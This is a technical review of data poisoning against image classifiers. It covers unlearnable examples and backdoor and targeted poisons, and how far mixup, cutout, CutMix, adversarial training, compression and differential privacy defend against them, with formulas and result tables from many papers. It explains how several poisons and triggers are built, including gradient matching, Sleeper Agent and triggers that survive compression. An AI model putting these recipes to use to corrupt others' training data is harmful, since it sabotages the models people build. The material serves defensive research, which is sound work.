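# Mixup, cutout, CutMix, adversarial training and image compression as defences against data poisoning

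## Unlearnable examples and how a defence against them is scored

Unlearnable examples are correctly labelled training images with a small added perturbation, usually too faint for a person to notice. A classifier (a program that learns to assign labels to images) trained on them does well on the perturbed images but fails on ordinary ones. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed the technique as a way for people to make the photographs they post online useless to anyone who trains on them without asking. Unlearnable examples are also known as availability poisons.

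This work is usually motivated by web scraping. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a private company that collected more than three billion face images without consent to build commercial recognition models. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) adds a business motive. A social media company could perturb its users' pictures before showing them, which would protect the users' privacy and keep competitors from training on the company's data.

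Anyone who wants to train on such images can try mixup, cutout or CutMix, which are routine ways of altering images during training and add almost no computation. Adversarial training, which trains the model on worst-case perturbed versions of each image, needs far more computation. Image compression, such as converting every picture to grayscale or saving it as a JPEG, needs little. How much accuracy any of these restores depends heavily on how the noise was made.

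The literature has no settled names for the two sides. Huang and colleagues call the data owner the "defender". *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of poisons and countermeasures, calls the owner the "attacker" and whoever trains on the data the "defender". *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) calls the owner the "protector" and the other side the "exploiter". Plainer terms are "poisoner" for whoever perturbs the images and "trainer" for whoever trains on them. The measurements don't depend on whether the poisoner is a photographer guarding her own portraits or a saboteur, or whether the trainer is a scraper or a hospital with a tampered dataset.

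### Three aims of data poisoning

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A backdoor poisoner adds a trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner, to some training images. The model then behaves normally except on images with that square, to which it gives the label the poisoner chose. A targeted poisoner wants an error on one chosen input, such as a particular photograph, and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone. An availability poisoner wants the model to fail on everything it has not seen before, which is the aim of unlearnable examples.

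The aims also differ in how much data the poisoner changes. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, assume that the poisoner controls the server that hosts the images and can perturb all of them, or at least a large portion. No single measure suits all three aims. A model with a backdoor keeps its accuracy on clean images, so a tester has to count how often the trigger works. An availability poison does its damage by lowering that accuracy, so the tester measures accuracy directly. Mixup therefore has to be tested separately on unlearnable examples, whatever its results against backdoors.

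### The two-level problem

Training a classifier f means choosing its parameters θ so that the loss L, a number that grows as predictions depart from the labels, becomes small. The poisoner starts from clean images xᵢ with labels yᵢ and adds a perturbation δᵢ to each, no larger than a budget ε. The ideal perturbations solve this problem:

maximise over δ: E[ L( f(x; θ(δ)), y ) ] for clean pairs (x, y),

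where θ(δ) = argmin over θ of Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ ), and ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i.

The second line describes an ordinary trainer who minimises the loss on the poisoned images. The first line describes the poisoner, who wants the resulting model to have the largest possible loss on clean images. Nobody can solve this problem directly for a neural network because, as Fowl and colleagues point out, improving δ by even one step would require working backwards through the entire training run. Every practical poisoning method therefore replaces the problem with an easier one.

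The trainer modifies the second line. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the trainer applies a countermeasure C to each image and minimises Σᵢ L( f(C(xᵢ + δᵢ); θ), yᵢ ). Compression fits this form exactly, but Mixup and CutMix also alter the labels, and adversarial training changes the training procedure itself. The trainer has the advantage of acting second. In the setting of Huang and colleagues, the poisoner can add noise only once, before uploading the images, and cannot revise it later. The trainer can respond with any method, including ones invented years later.

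Researchers measure the perturbation budget in different ways. The most common limit is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which means that no colour value moves by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm limits the perturbation's overall length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so an L2 budget of 1 spread evenly comes to about 4.6 steps per value. The L0 norm limits how many pixels are altered, but not how far each one moves.

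### How poisoners make the noise

Many poisoners use a surrogate model, their own stand-in for the network the trainer will later train. Error-minimizing noise (EM), the original method of Huang and colleagues, replaces the two-level problem with a double minimisation, choosing both θ and δ to make Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) small. The procedure trains the surrogate for a few steps, adjusts the noise to lower the surrogate's loss further, and repeats until the surrogate's error rate drops below a set threshold. The rationale is that a network has nothing to learn from an image whose loss is already near zero. The resulting model's poor performance on clean test images is an empirical finding, since the objective does not include those images.

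Targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP) takes nearly the opposite approach. Fowl and colleagues start with a surrogate trained on clean data and perturb each image until the surrogate assigns it to a different class. An image of a hen, for example, gains features that the surrogate associates with ostriches but keeps the label "hen", so a model trained on such images learns the wrong association. When the researchers relabelled the images with the surrogate's predicted classes, models trained on them did almost as well as models trained on clean data, which suggests that TAP works like mislabelling. "Targeted" here refers to the wrong class that each perturbation aims at, not to targeted poisoning of a single input. An untargeted version, which only increases the surrogate's loss, works about as well on small images.

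The remaining methods need no surrogate. For linearly separable perturbations (LSP), Yu and colleagues draw random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, one corner for each class, and enlarge each number into a uniform 8-by-8-pixel patch. This produces a faint pattern of blocks that even a very simple classifier can sort by class. Making this noise for a standard dataset took less than three seconds on one processor, compared with about an hour on a graphics card for EM or adversarial examples.

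Autoregressive noise (AR), from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, starts with two rows and two columns of random values and fills in the rest with a sliding 3 by 3 window. Each new value is a fixed weighted sum of the eight other values in the window. The weights differ from class to class, which ties the noise to the label. The method then discards the random border and scales the noise to the L2 budget. The noise does not depend on the images, and the researchers reused one set of ten such processes on three datasets.

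One-pixel shortcut (OPS) changes the fewest pixels, just one per image. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) pick one position and one colour for each class and set that pixel to that colour in every image of the class. They consider only the eight colours with each channel fully on or fully off, which gives 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 options on a 32 by 32 image. They choose the option that best combines a large average difference from the original pixels with little variation in that difference from image to image.

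The table shows how accurately a ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, classifies clean test images after training on CIFAR-10 images that are all poisoned. Random guessing would score 10%. Each original score comes from the paper that proposed the poison. Qin and colleagues re-ran all five poisons under the same training settings.

| Poison | Surrogate model | Budget | Original score (%) | Score in APBench (%) |
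|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | trained alongside the noise | L-infinity, 8/255 | 19.93 | 20.78 |
| TAP | trained beforehand on clean data | L-infinity, 8/255 | 6.25 (untargeted) | 6.27 |
| LSP | none | L2, 1.30 | 13.54 | 13.06 |
| AR | none | L2, 1.00 | 11.75 | 11.74 |
| OPS | none | one pixel | 15.56 | 14.69 |

The two columns agree to within a point, so there is little doubt about the damage to a model trained without a defence. TAP pushes accuracy below chance, as expected from a poison that teaches wrong associations.

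### Class-wise and sample-wise noise

Class-wise noise adds the same perturbation to every image of a class, x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δ(yᵢ), so a dataset with ten classes needs only ten patterns. Sample-wise noise gives each image its own perturbation, x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments, random noise drawn separately for each image leaves test accuracy at about 90%, while one random pattern per class lowers it to about 10%. A pattern shared by a whole class predicts the label, so a network can lower its training loss by learning the pattern instead of the picture. This shortcut fails on clean test images because they lack the pattern.

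Class-wise noise is also easier to expose, because averaging the images of a class recovers it, and a trainer who has one clean original can subtract the noise from the whole class. EM noise can be either class-wise or specific to each image. TAP, LSP and AR give each image its own noise, though LSP and AR generate it with a class-specific procedure. OPS sets a pixel at the same position to the same colour in every image of a class, but the size of the change depends on the pixel's original value.

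Wu and colleagues tested whether networks learn the noise by moving each perturbation to a different image and giving that image the perturbation's original label. A ResNet-18 trained on OPS images predicted 72.43% of these labels correctly on shuffled OPS noise, and one trained on EM images predicted 48.97% correctly on shuffled EM noise. A network trained on clean data scored about 10% on either because it relied on image content. The same clean network correctly classified 94.00% of the unshuffled EM images and 99.52% of the unshuffled OPS images, so the perturbed images had kept their content, which the poisoned networks had mostly not learned to use.

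### Mixup, cutout and CutMix

Mixup, cutout and CutMix are older than unlearnable examples and were designed to improve accuracy on clean data. They are used in addition to the basic augmentation that most people apply when training image models. On CIFAR-10, this means padding each image by 4 pixels, cropping it back to 32 by 32 at a random position, and mirroring it half of the time. The undefended scores in APBench already come from models trained with random crops and flips.

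In the formulas, y is a list of ten numbers with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Mixup, from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blends two randomly chosen training images and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

Suppose mixup blends an image of a cat, with weight λ = 0.7, and an image of a lorry, with weight 0.3. A pixel with a red value of 200 in the cat image and 100 in the lorry image becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170, and the label becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 lorry. The trainer repeatedly draws a new λ between 0 and 1 from a Beta(α, α) distribution during training. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues set α to 1, which makes every weight equally likely.

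Cutout hides a square of the image and leaves the label alone:

x̃ = M ⊙ x and ỹ = y,

where M is a mask of zeros inside the square and ones outside, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, settled on a 16 by 16 square for CIFAR-10. It covers 256 of the 1,024 pixels, a quarter of the image, when it lies wholly inside. They choose its centre at random and let it hang over the edge, so a square centred on a corner hides only 64 pixels, about 6%. They found this overhang important for good results, probably because the network then sees some images nearly whole.

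CutMix fills the hole with a piece of another image and splits the label by area:

x̃ = M ⊙ xᵢ + (1 − M) ⊙ xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ,

where λ is the share of the area that still belongs to the first image. A 16 by 16 piece of the lorry pasted onto the cat covers a quarter of the picture, so the label becomes 0.75 cat and 0.25 lorry. Every pixel comes from one image or the other at full strength, whereas mixup fades both.

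Mixup, cutout and CutMix all improve accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the test error of a ResNet-18 variant from 5.6% to 4.2%, and cutout lowered the test error of a standard ResNet-18 from 4.72% to 3.99%. *CutMix* (2019) reports a gain of 2.28 percentage points for a larger network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The score

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The score is accuracy on the clean test images. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data usually reaches 94 to 95%, though Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report 93.62%. Part of this spread probably comes from training length, which ranges from 60 to 200 epochs (passes through the data) in these experiments, so a difference of one point between papers means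 little. Some studies add SVHN (photographed digits), CIFAR-100, which has a hundred finer classes, or a 100-class part of ImageNet. A test accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing on CIFAR-10, but guessing scores only 1% when there are a hundred equally common classes.

Scoring a defence requires two accuracies, one after training on poisoned data and one after training on clean data, both with the defence applied. The clean accuracy loss is how far the second falls below the accuracy of ordinary clean training. Results on AR noise show why both are needed. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 11.90% accuracy after training on the poisoned data with cutout and 11.75% without it, so cutout recovered almost nothing, although it does not lower accuracy on clean data. Adversarial training at an L2 radius of 0.5 reached 81.27% on the poisoned data and 81.19% on clean data. It removed the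 poison's effect completely, but it would lower accuracy by more than 12 points for a trainer whose images were not poisoned.

A defence's score should also be reported with the poison's budget, because a defence that does nothing can look perfect against a weak poison. Huang and colleagues found that error-minimizing (EM) noise at 8/255 cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on SVHN to 8.22%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues limited EM noise to an L2 length of 1, a tighter budget, and measured 96.82%, no worse than clean training.

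A defence's score can also depend on when training stops. Huang and colleagues found that a network trained on class-wise random noise first learns something useful and collapses only after about the fifteenth epoch, so a trainer who stops early avoids most of the harm. Early stopping did not work against EM noise. Choosing when to stop also requires some clean labelled images to test on. Training accuracy can't be used to detect the problem, because it rises to nearly 100% on poisoned data, and images held back from the same poisoned collection would probably mislead the trainer too, since they contain the same shortcut.

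## The case for mixup and CutMix: backdoors and targeted poisons

The case for mixup and CutMix as defences comes from experiments in which the poisoner alters only a small part of the training data. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested them against one backdoor and one targeted poison, both on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Many trainers already used these augmentations, so the defence would require almost no change to their training. The main alternative against strong targeted poisons was to add noise during training, which lowered accuracy considerably.

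### A patch on one class

For the backdoor, the researchers pasted a 4-by-4-pixel patch onto training images of a target class. After training, they pasted the same patch onto test images of another class and counted how many the model assigned to the target class. They patched 500 of the target class's 5,000 training images (1% of the whole dataset) in one version and all 5,000 in the other. In *DP-InstaHide*, a longer follow-up, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 20 runs instead of four.

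| Experiment | Augmentation | Attack success, 500 patched (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Attack success, 5,000 patched (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, 4 runs | crops and flips at most | 57 | 94 | 100 | 85 |
| 2020, 4 runs | mixup | 42 | 95 | 100 | 85 |
| 2020, 4 runs | CutMix | 23 | 95 | 36 | 94 |
| 2021, 20 runs | crops and flips at most | 45.6 | 94.3 | 98.3 | 85.0 |
| 2021, 20 runs | mixup | 23.9 | 94.4 | 99.8 | 85.3 |
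| 2021, 20 runs | CutMix | 7.0 | 95.1 | 14.1 | 94.2 |

CutMix worked well in both versions and did not lower accuracy. It did far better than two filters that try to detect poisoned images by their unusual features inside a trained network. With 500 patched images, the filters left attack success at 48.3% and 44.0%, about the same as with no defence.

Mixup gave some protection when a tenth of the class carried the patch, but none when the whole class did. With the whole class patched, test accuracy fell nearly ten points to 85%, roughly the drop from failing on one class out of ten. The network had learned to use the patch as a shortcut and had learned little else about the class. CutMix brought accuracy back to 94%, but mixup left it at 85%.

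### A single photograph as the target

The targeted poison was Witches' Brew, a method for making a model give a chosen wrong label to one chosen test photograph. The training images keep their correct labels and contain no visible patch. The poisoner instead works on the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters. Let g_adv be the gradient that would teach the model the wrong label for the target photograph, and g_train the gradient that the poisoned images produce. The poisoner adjusts the perturbations to minimise

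A = 1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (‖g_train‖ ‖g_adv‖).

When A is close to 0, the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, so training on correctly labelled pictures of dogs, for example, also pushes the model towards classifying one particular cat as a dog.

Borgnia and colleagues let the poisoner change 1% of the images by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit for unlearnable examples. They also tested an adaptive poisoner, who knows which augmentation the trainer uses and computes the perturbations on a surrogate model trained with the same augmentation. For comparison they used differentially private training (DP-SGD), which limits the size of each gradient and adds random noise so that a few images cannot change the model much. They averaged each attack success rate over 20 runs, each with a new target photograph and a new model.

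| Defence | Success, poisoner unaware (%) | Success, adaptive poisoner (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90 | 90 | 92.08 |
| Mixup, two images | 45 | 72 | 91.50 |
| Mixup, four images | 5 | 55 | 87.45 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 | 91.62 |
| Cutout | 60 | 81.25 | 91.64 |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5 | 20 | 86.05 |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 77 | 86 | 91.33 |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 1 | 40 | 81.62 |

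These results support a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. Ordinary mixup, CutMix and cutout lowered accuracy by about half a point, but an adaptive poisoner still succeeded at least 60% of the time against each of them. The strong protection came from mixing four images, which lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, and from MaxUp, which lowered it by 6.0. MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image, here with cutout, and trains on the copy with the highest loss. Against a poisoner unaware of the defence, both methods still offered a better tradeoff between protection and accuracy than DP-SGD. When the poisoner adapted, MaxUp also had a lower attack success rate and higher accuracy than the noisier DP-SGD.

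The adaptive poisoner succeeded in 60% of runs against CutMix, compared with 75% for the unaware one, although knowing about the defence should never hurt an attacker. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that the poisoner cannot predict where CutMix will cut. That would explain why the knowledge did not help, but with 20 runs, the 15-point difference amounts to only about three runs and may be chance.

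*DP-InstaHide* tests other poisons, with equally mixed results. In Poison Frogs, an older method, the poisoner perturbs training images until a known, already trained network represents them almost exactly as it represents the target photograph. Mixup and CutMix each cut its success rate from 80% to 5%. Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target's representation with those of several poisoned images, still succeeded 70% of the time against mixup and 50% against CutMix, down from 95%. Two backdoors that keep the correct labels succeeded 60% and 65% of the time with no defence, 20% and 25% with mixup, and 10% and 15% with CutMix. On ImageNet, the success rate of Witches' Brew fell from 90% to 50% with ordinary mixup and to 30% when the trainer mixed four images, though over only ten trials.

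### Why mixing weakens a small number of poisons

Mixing dilutes the poison because most of the other images are clean. If 1% of the training images carry a perturbation, a poisoned image has a clean partner about 99% of the time. An even blend of two images reduces a perturbation of 16/255 to 8/255, and an even blend of four reduces it to 4/255. The blend's label and gradient also differ from those the poisoner planned for.

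A second explanation concerns the decision boundary, the surface between images a network assigns to different classes. Borgnia and colleagues compare a targeted poison to gerrymandering. The network labels almost all images sensibly, but the poison bends the boundary around a single photograph to put it in the wrong class. Mixup trains the network to change its output gradually between any two training images, which makes such small, oddly shaped regions harder to sustain.

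CutMix acts on a visible patch more directly. It may cover the patch with part of another image while the target class keeps most of the label, so the network sees members of the class without the patch. It may also paste the patch into an image where the target class has only a small share of the label. Mixup never separates the patch from the label. If the whole class carries the patch, a blend with 0.7 of the target class in its label also contains the patch at 0.7 of its strength, so the patch still predicts the label perfectly. This is why mixup failed when the poisoner patched all 5,000 images.

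### Later tests

The 2020 claim has held up for visible patches but not for poisons computed by optimisation. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) put a 4 by 4 patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. CutMix reduced the success rate of a checkerboard patch from 69.89% to 25.80%, and of a small Firefox logo from 79.68% to 25.62%. It lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point or less. With DP-SGD, accuracy fell to about 69% and the logo still succeeded 94.40% of the time.

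Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, built a harder backdoor, whose trigger patch never appears in the training data. The poisoner uses gradient matching, as in Witches' Brew, to perturb 1% of the images so that training on them teaches the model to respond to the patch. The poisoner chooses the images with the largest gradients and periodically retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data. The attack succeeded 85.27% of the time without a defence and 69.75% of the time with mixup, which left the model with 91.32% accuracy. DP-SGD reduced the success rate to 13.14%, but accuracy fell to 70%. Three of the researchers had also worked on the 2020 paper, so they had no reason to want mixup to fail.

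This may be partly because ordinary mixup often dilutes an image only slightly. When every blending weight is equally likely, one of the two images has a weight of at least 0.75 in half of all blends. Souri and colleagues also found that the attack depends strongly on the size of the perturbation, and its success rate fell to 37.32% when they halved the budget to 8/255.

A trainer can get better protection by preparing for a particular kind of poison. Geiping and colleagues generate new poisons throughout training and teach the model to classify both the poisoned images and their intended targets correctly. They regard mixup and cutout as special cases of this method, where the attack either lays a faint copy of the target over a training image (mixup) or pastes on a grey patch (cutout). In 20 trials, their full method reduced the success rate of adaptive gradient matching from 90% to 0%.

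They also compared their method with ordinary adversarial training against a feature-collision poison, retraining only the network's last layer. Adversarial training with changes of up to 8/255 cut attack success from 100% to 5%, but accuracy fell from 91.97% to 77.80%. With their own method, attack success was 10% and accuracy was 88.64%.

More recent work gives mixing a smaller role. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) describes a defence for semi-supervised learning, where most training images have no labels. Blurring the images and changing the training objective cut backdoor success from 90% to 1%, but also lowered accuracy on clean data. The researchers then added mixup to recover some of that accuracy without making the model vulnerable to the backdoor again. Mixing is applied during training, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished model. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks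 via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) addresses that situation by combining parts of several models.

Other ways of changing the images are also weak against a poisoner who plans for them. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) examines training sets enlarged with synthetic images. These images weakened most existing backdoors that keep the correct labels, but one designed for this setting succeeded almost every time on two of the datasets and 39.91% of the time on a third with 196 classes.

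Image compression has a similar record against backdoors. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, found that formats such as JPEG disable many invisible triggers, because the triggers depend on fine detail that compression discards. They then created triggers that survive compression, by controlling how much detail the encoder keeps in each part of the image. Anyone who downloads the resulting file can open it with ordinary software.

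Borgnia and colleagues included an adaptive test in 2020, in which the poisoner knows about the defence. Such tests are very rare, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences. The reviewers also implemented 15 defences, and those they re-tested on harder datasets and against adaptive, stealthy attacks did substantially worse than their published results.

### What differential privacy guarantees

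An experiment can only cover the poisons that someone has thought to try. *DP-InstaHide* therefore offers a mathematical guarantee based on differential privacy, a limit on how much any one example can affect the result of a random procedure. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

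With ε = 0.1, adding, removing or replacing one example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%.

DP-InstaHide gets this property by changing the data. The trainer averages k images and adds random noise η to every pixel value, drawn from a Laplace distribution of scale σ:

z = (x₁ + … + x_k)/k + η.

In a dataset of n images, any one image enters a given mixture with probability k/n. When it does, it can shift the average by at most 1/k, if the images are scaled so that the differences between any two, added up over all pixel values, come to no more than 1. The noise hides a shift of that size up to a factor of e^(1/(kσ)). For T mixtures, the total is

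ε = T × log(1 + (k/n)(e^(1/(kσ)) − 1)), which is never more than T/(kσ).

Without mixing, k is 1 and the simpler bound is T/σ, so mixing k images makes that bound k times stronger.

The guarantee is still very weak at realistic settings. With n = T = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and noise of σ = 16/255, the formula gives ε of about 256,000 without mixing and about 211 when the trainer mixes four images. Mixing reduces ε more than a thousandfold, but e^ε is still about e^211, which has 92 digits. The scaling condition weakens the guarantee further. Two CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can differ by up to 3,072 in total, so noise of 16/255 on ordinary images gives a far larger ε.

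The link from privacy to poisoning comes from Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. Suppose a poisoner changes m training examples in order to raise the model's error rate on clean images. Replacing one example can multiply the expected error by at most e^ε. Replacing a second can multiply it by e^ε again, and after m replacements

expected error after poisoning ≤ e^(mε) × expected error before.

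The factor e^(mε), called the group-privacy factor, gives a useful bound when few examples are poisoned and ε is small. If a model has an error rate of 5% and ε is 0.1, ten poisoned images can raise the expected error to no more than 13.6%. With 30 poisoned images, the bound reaches 100%, which any model satisfies. At ε = 211, a single poisoned image makes the bound useless.

The theorem therefore cannot account for the protection measured in the experiments. *DP-InstaHide* says the gap arises because differential privacy covers the worst case, which rarely occurs. It also reports that attack success followed the theory's predictions surprisingly well across noise levels and numbers of mixed images. Adding noise of 16/255 to MaxUp completely stopped the adaptive version of Witches' Brew. The original abstract states that strong augmentations "nullify poison attacks". A later, retitled version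 of *DP-InstaHide* calls the privacy guarantee a strong foundation for building defences.

For unlearnable examples, m is usually the size of the whole dataset. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images perturbed and ε = 0.1, the group-privacy factor is e^5,000. Reducing the factor to 2 would require an ε of about 0.000014. But the inequality holds for any replacement of the training images, even with blank squares. A procedure with an ε that small would have to produce an accurate classifier from blank squares at least half as often as from real photographs. No procedure that learns from its data can do that, so differential privacy cannot give a useful guarantee when the poisoner has changed every image.

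## What mixup, cutout and CutMix do against unlearnable examples

Mixup, cutout and CutMix restore little accuracy when every training image carries a perturbation. Five studies trained a ResNet-18 on fully poisoned CIFAR-10 images with each of the three, and in most cases the network still misclassified more than 70% of the clean test images. The clearest exception is the one-pixel shortcut (OPS), which CutMix and cutout weaken greatly. Mixup also helps against error-minimizing noise (EM), but the size of the gain varies widely between studies.

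### The first test

Huang and colleagues ran the first test of these augmentations in the paper that introduced EM. They added one stronger augmentation at a time to the random crops and flips used in their earlier experiments. Against sample-wise noise, accuracy was 19.93% with none added, 19.30% with cutout, 22.40% with CutMix and 58.51% with mixup. Against class-wise noise, it was 16.42% with none, 14.62% with cutout, 16.19% with CutMix and 17.63% with mixup. Training on clean data gave 94.95%.

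They concluded that strong augmentation removes sample-wise noise to some extent and class-wise noise far less. The claim about sample-wise noise holds for mixup and for a fourth method, Fast AutoAugment, but cutout and CutMix changed accuracy by less than 3 points. Their version of Fast AutoAugment changes contrast, brightness and sharpness, rotates the image and applies cutout. It reached 42.70% accuracy on sample-wise noise and 22.89% on class-wise noise.

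Another experiment suggests that augmentation works better when the noise varies within a class. Huang and colleagues made two sets of class-wise noise and gave each image one of its class's two patterns at random. Fast AutoAugment then raised accuracy from 25.41% to 56.20%, a gain of 31 points, compared with about 6 when each class had a single pattern. They point out that class-wise noise becomes sample-wise noise when there are enough patterns.

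### Wider tests on CIFAR-10

In 2023, Liu and colleagues repeated the test on 12 poisons. With EM, the network's accuracy was 21.05% without added augmentation, 20.63% with cutout, 26.19% with CutMix and 32.83% with mixup. Accuracy stayed below 20% throughout for targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP) and for SEP, which computes its noise from several saved stages of a surrogate's training. Of the three augmentations, mixup helped most against SEP, raising accuracy from 3.85% to 15.59%. Mixup also raised accuracy from 25.44% to 34.48% against robust error-minimizing noise (REM), a version of EM whose surrogate undergoes adversarial training.

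Two poisons in that study did much less damage even without a defence. HYPO, which is error-minimizing noise from a surrogate already trained on clean data, left accuracy at 71.54%. TensorClog, which is designed to shrink training gradients, left it at 88.70%. None of the three augmentations changed either figure by more than 4 points, so high accuracy on these poisons is weak evidence that a defence works.

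Mixup also helped less when the noise was stronger. When Liu and colleagues doubled the noise budget to 16/255, its gain fell from about 12 points to 4 against EM and from 9 to 5 against REM. Their results for linearly separable perturbations (LSP) are identical to the second decimal at both budgets, probably because of a copying error.

Qin and colleagues tested nine of the same poisons later in 2023 and found the same general pattern. For Deep Confuse, which uses a trained network to generate its noise, mixup raised accuracy from 15.19% to 25.07% in their tests and from 16.30% to 19.39% in Liu and colleagues' tests.

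These augmentations recover even less accuracy against newer poisons. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight poisons, and accuracy never exceeded 27.22% with any combination of poison and augmentation. Stable error-minimizing noise (SEM), a successor to REM, kept accuracy between 14% and 16%, and TUE, which targets training both with and without labels, kept it at about 11%. The paper's own method, MI-UE, adjusts the noise so that the network's internal representations of images from the same class become more alike. With MI-UE, accuracy was 10.13% with cutout, 10.17% with CutMix and 10.78% with mixup, barely above the 9.95% without them.

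Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, obtained a similar result with a far simpler surrogate. Their poison, PIL, uses a linear classifier f, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values. For an image x with label y, the poisoner chooses the noise δ to minimise

λ × CE( f(δ), y ) + (1 − λ) × KL( f(x − δ), uniform ).

The first term is small when f can predict the label from the noise alone. The second is small when f gives every class about the same probability for the altered image x − δ. The researchers set λ to 0.9, limit δ to 8/255 and subtract it from the image. Making the noise for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds, compared with about 27 minutes for EM. A network trained on PIL images scored 12.87% with crops and flips alone, 14.62% with cutout, 10.79% with CutMix and 11.05% with mixup.

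The table compares seven of the poisons that appear in more than one study. All scores are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the first column of scores is for training without any of the three augmentations. AR is the autoregressive noise. NTGA computes its noise from a mathematical approximation of very wide networks.

| Poison | Study | None added (%) | Cutout (%) | CutMix (%) | Mixup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
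| No poison | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 94.68 | 95.10 | 95.50 | 95.01 |
| No poison | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | 94.45 | 95.53 | 96.43 | 95.83 |
| No poison | Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026 | 91.45 | 92.71 | 93.49 | 93.87 |
| EM, class-wise | Huang and colleagues, 2021 | 16.42 | 14.62 | 16.19 | 17.63 |
| EM, sample-wise | Huang and colleagues, 2021 | 19.93 | 19.30 | 22.40 | 58.51 |
| EM | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 21.05 | 20.63 | 26.19 | 32.83 |
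| EM | Qin and colleagues, 2023 | 20.78 | 18.79 | 22.28 | 31.14 |
| EM | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | 24.17 | 22.90 | 24.08 | 27.22 |
| EM | Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026 | 24.82 | 23.47 | 29.39 | 48.26 |
| REM | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 25.44 | 26.54 | 29.02 | 34.48 |
| REM | Qin and colleagues, 2023 | 17.47 | 21.96 | 26.22 | 43.07 |
| REM | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | 22.94 | 26.49 | 24.44 | 18.74 |
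| REM | Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026 | 23.24 | 17.82 | 24.46 | 24.91 |
| TAP | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 8.17 | 10.04 | 10.73 | 19.14 |
| TAP | Qin and colleagues, 2023 | 6.27 | 9.88 | 14.21 | 15.46 |
| TAP | Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026 | 19.11 | 15.09 | 11.64 | 20.30 |
| LSP | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 19.07 | 19.87 | 20.89 | 26.99 |
| LSP | Qin and colleagues, 2023 | 13.06 | 14.96 | 17.69 | 18.77 |
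| LSP | Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026 | 23.92 | 23.74 | 21.11 | 26.41 |
| AR | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 13.28 | 12.07 | 12.39 | 13.25 |
| AR | Qin and colleagues, 2023 | 11.74 | 10.95 | 12.60 | 14.15 |
| AR | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | 17.41 | 12.84 | 16.20 | 16.24 |
| AR | Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026 | 17.57 | 10.57 | 14.05 | 15.87 |
| NTGA | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 42.46 | 42.07 | 27.16 | 43.03 |
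| NTGA | Qin and colleagues, 2023 | 22.76 | 13.78 | 12.91 | 20.59 |
| NTGA | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | 23.11 | 17.65 | 25.53 | 19.04 |
| NTGA | Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026 | 30.22 | 25.86 | 15.80 | 17.34 |
| OPS | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 36.55 | 67.94 | 76.40 | 45.06 |
| OPS | Qin and colleagues, 2023 | 14.69 | 52.98 | 64.72 | 49.27 |

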